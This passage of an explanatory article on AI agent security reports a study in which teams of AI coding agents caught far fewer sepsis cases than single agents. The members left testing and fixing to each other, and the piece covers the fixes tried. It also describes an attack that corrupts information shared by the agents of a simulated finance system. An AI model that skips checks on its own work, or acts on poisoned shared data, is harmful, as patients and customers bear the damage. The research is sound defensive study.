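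OpenAI hopes users will come to trust its agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague or friend. Willison objects that he would let a trusted friend use a logged-in browser only because the friend would face social consequences for abusing that trust, and an AI system can't be held accountable in this way. Better training would not remove this objection. If he is right, an agent needs either tighter limits than an equally reliable person or a company that will pay for the damage caused by the agent's mistakes.

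### Adding agents instead of tools

A developer can also expand a deployment by having several agents share the work. Splitting the office assistant into two agents leaves fewer attack paths, but agents can be less careful when they work together, even if nobody attacks them.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of nine, a manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. In one task, they had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the test data, so the agents had to choose which goal to favour.

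With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points less of the sepsis cases than the single agent's did. The drop was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for the two weaker models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest drop, at 3 points, while the other models dropped by 12 to 17 points. A developer can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or even by testing the same team on another task.

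Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to someone else. The coders concentrated on their own parts and were less likely than a lone agent to test the whole program, to discover that it missed patients, or to fix it once they knew. In the sepsis task, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between single agents and teams. The explanation fitted the news task less well.

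A group chat helped some models but not others, and having agents review each other's work made little difference, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Teams did best when one coder was responsible for the safety of the whole system and had authority to change any file, and the manager wrote a safety specification for everyone. This brought the sepsis teams back to the level of single agents, and did the same in the news task for every model except Opus 4.6, which stayed 8 points below.

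A safety lead is one extra role, so it could be a low-overhead fix for large teams. But Srinivasan and colleagues compared only one agent with nine in these tasks, so their results can't show whether the problem grows with team size or whether one lead could oversee 50 coders. They also tested only Claude models.

Attackers can also exploit the connections between agents. Rahman and colleagues attacked a simulated finance system in which seven specialist agents, including ones for fraud and compliance, advise on requests such as money transfers. The attacks succeeded most often when they corrupted information that several agents shared. The agents then agreed because they had all read the same false data, so seven opinions gave little more protection than one. Similarly, a second agent that reviews the office assistant's payments would add little protection if it took the supplier's account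 number from the same notes as the assistant.
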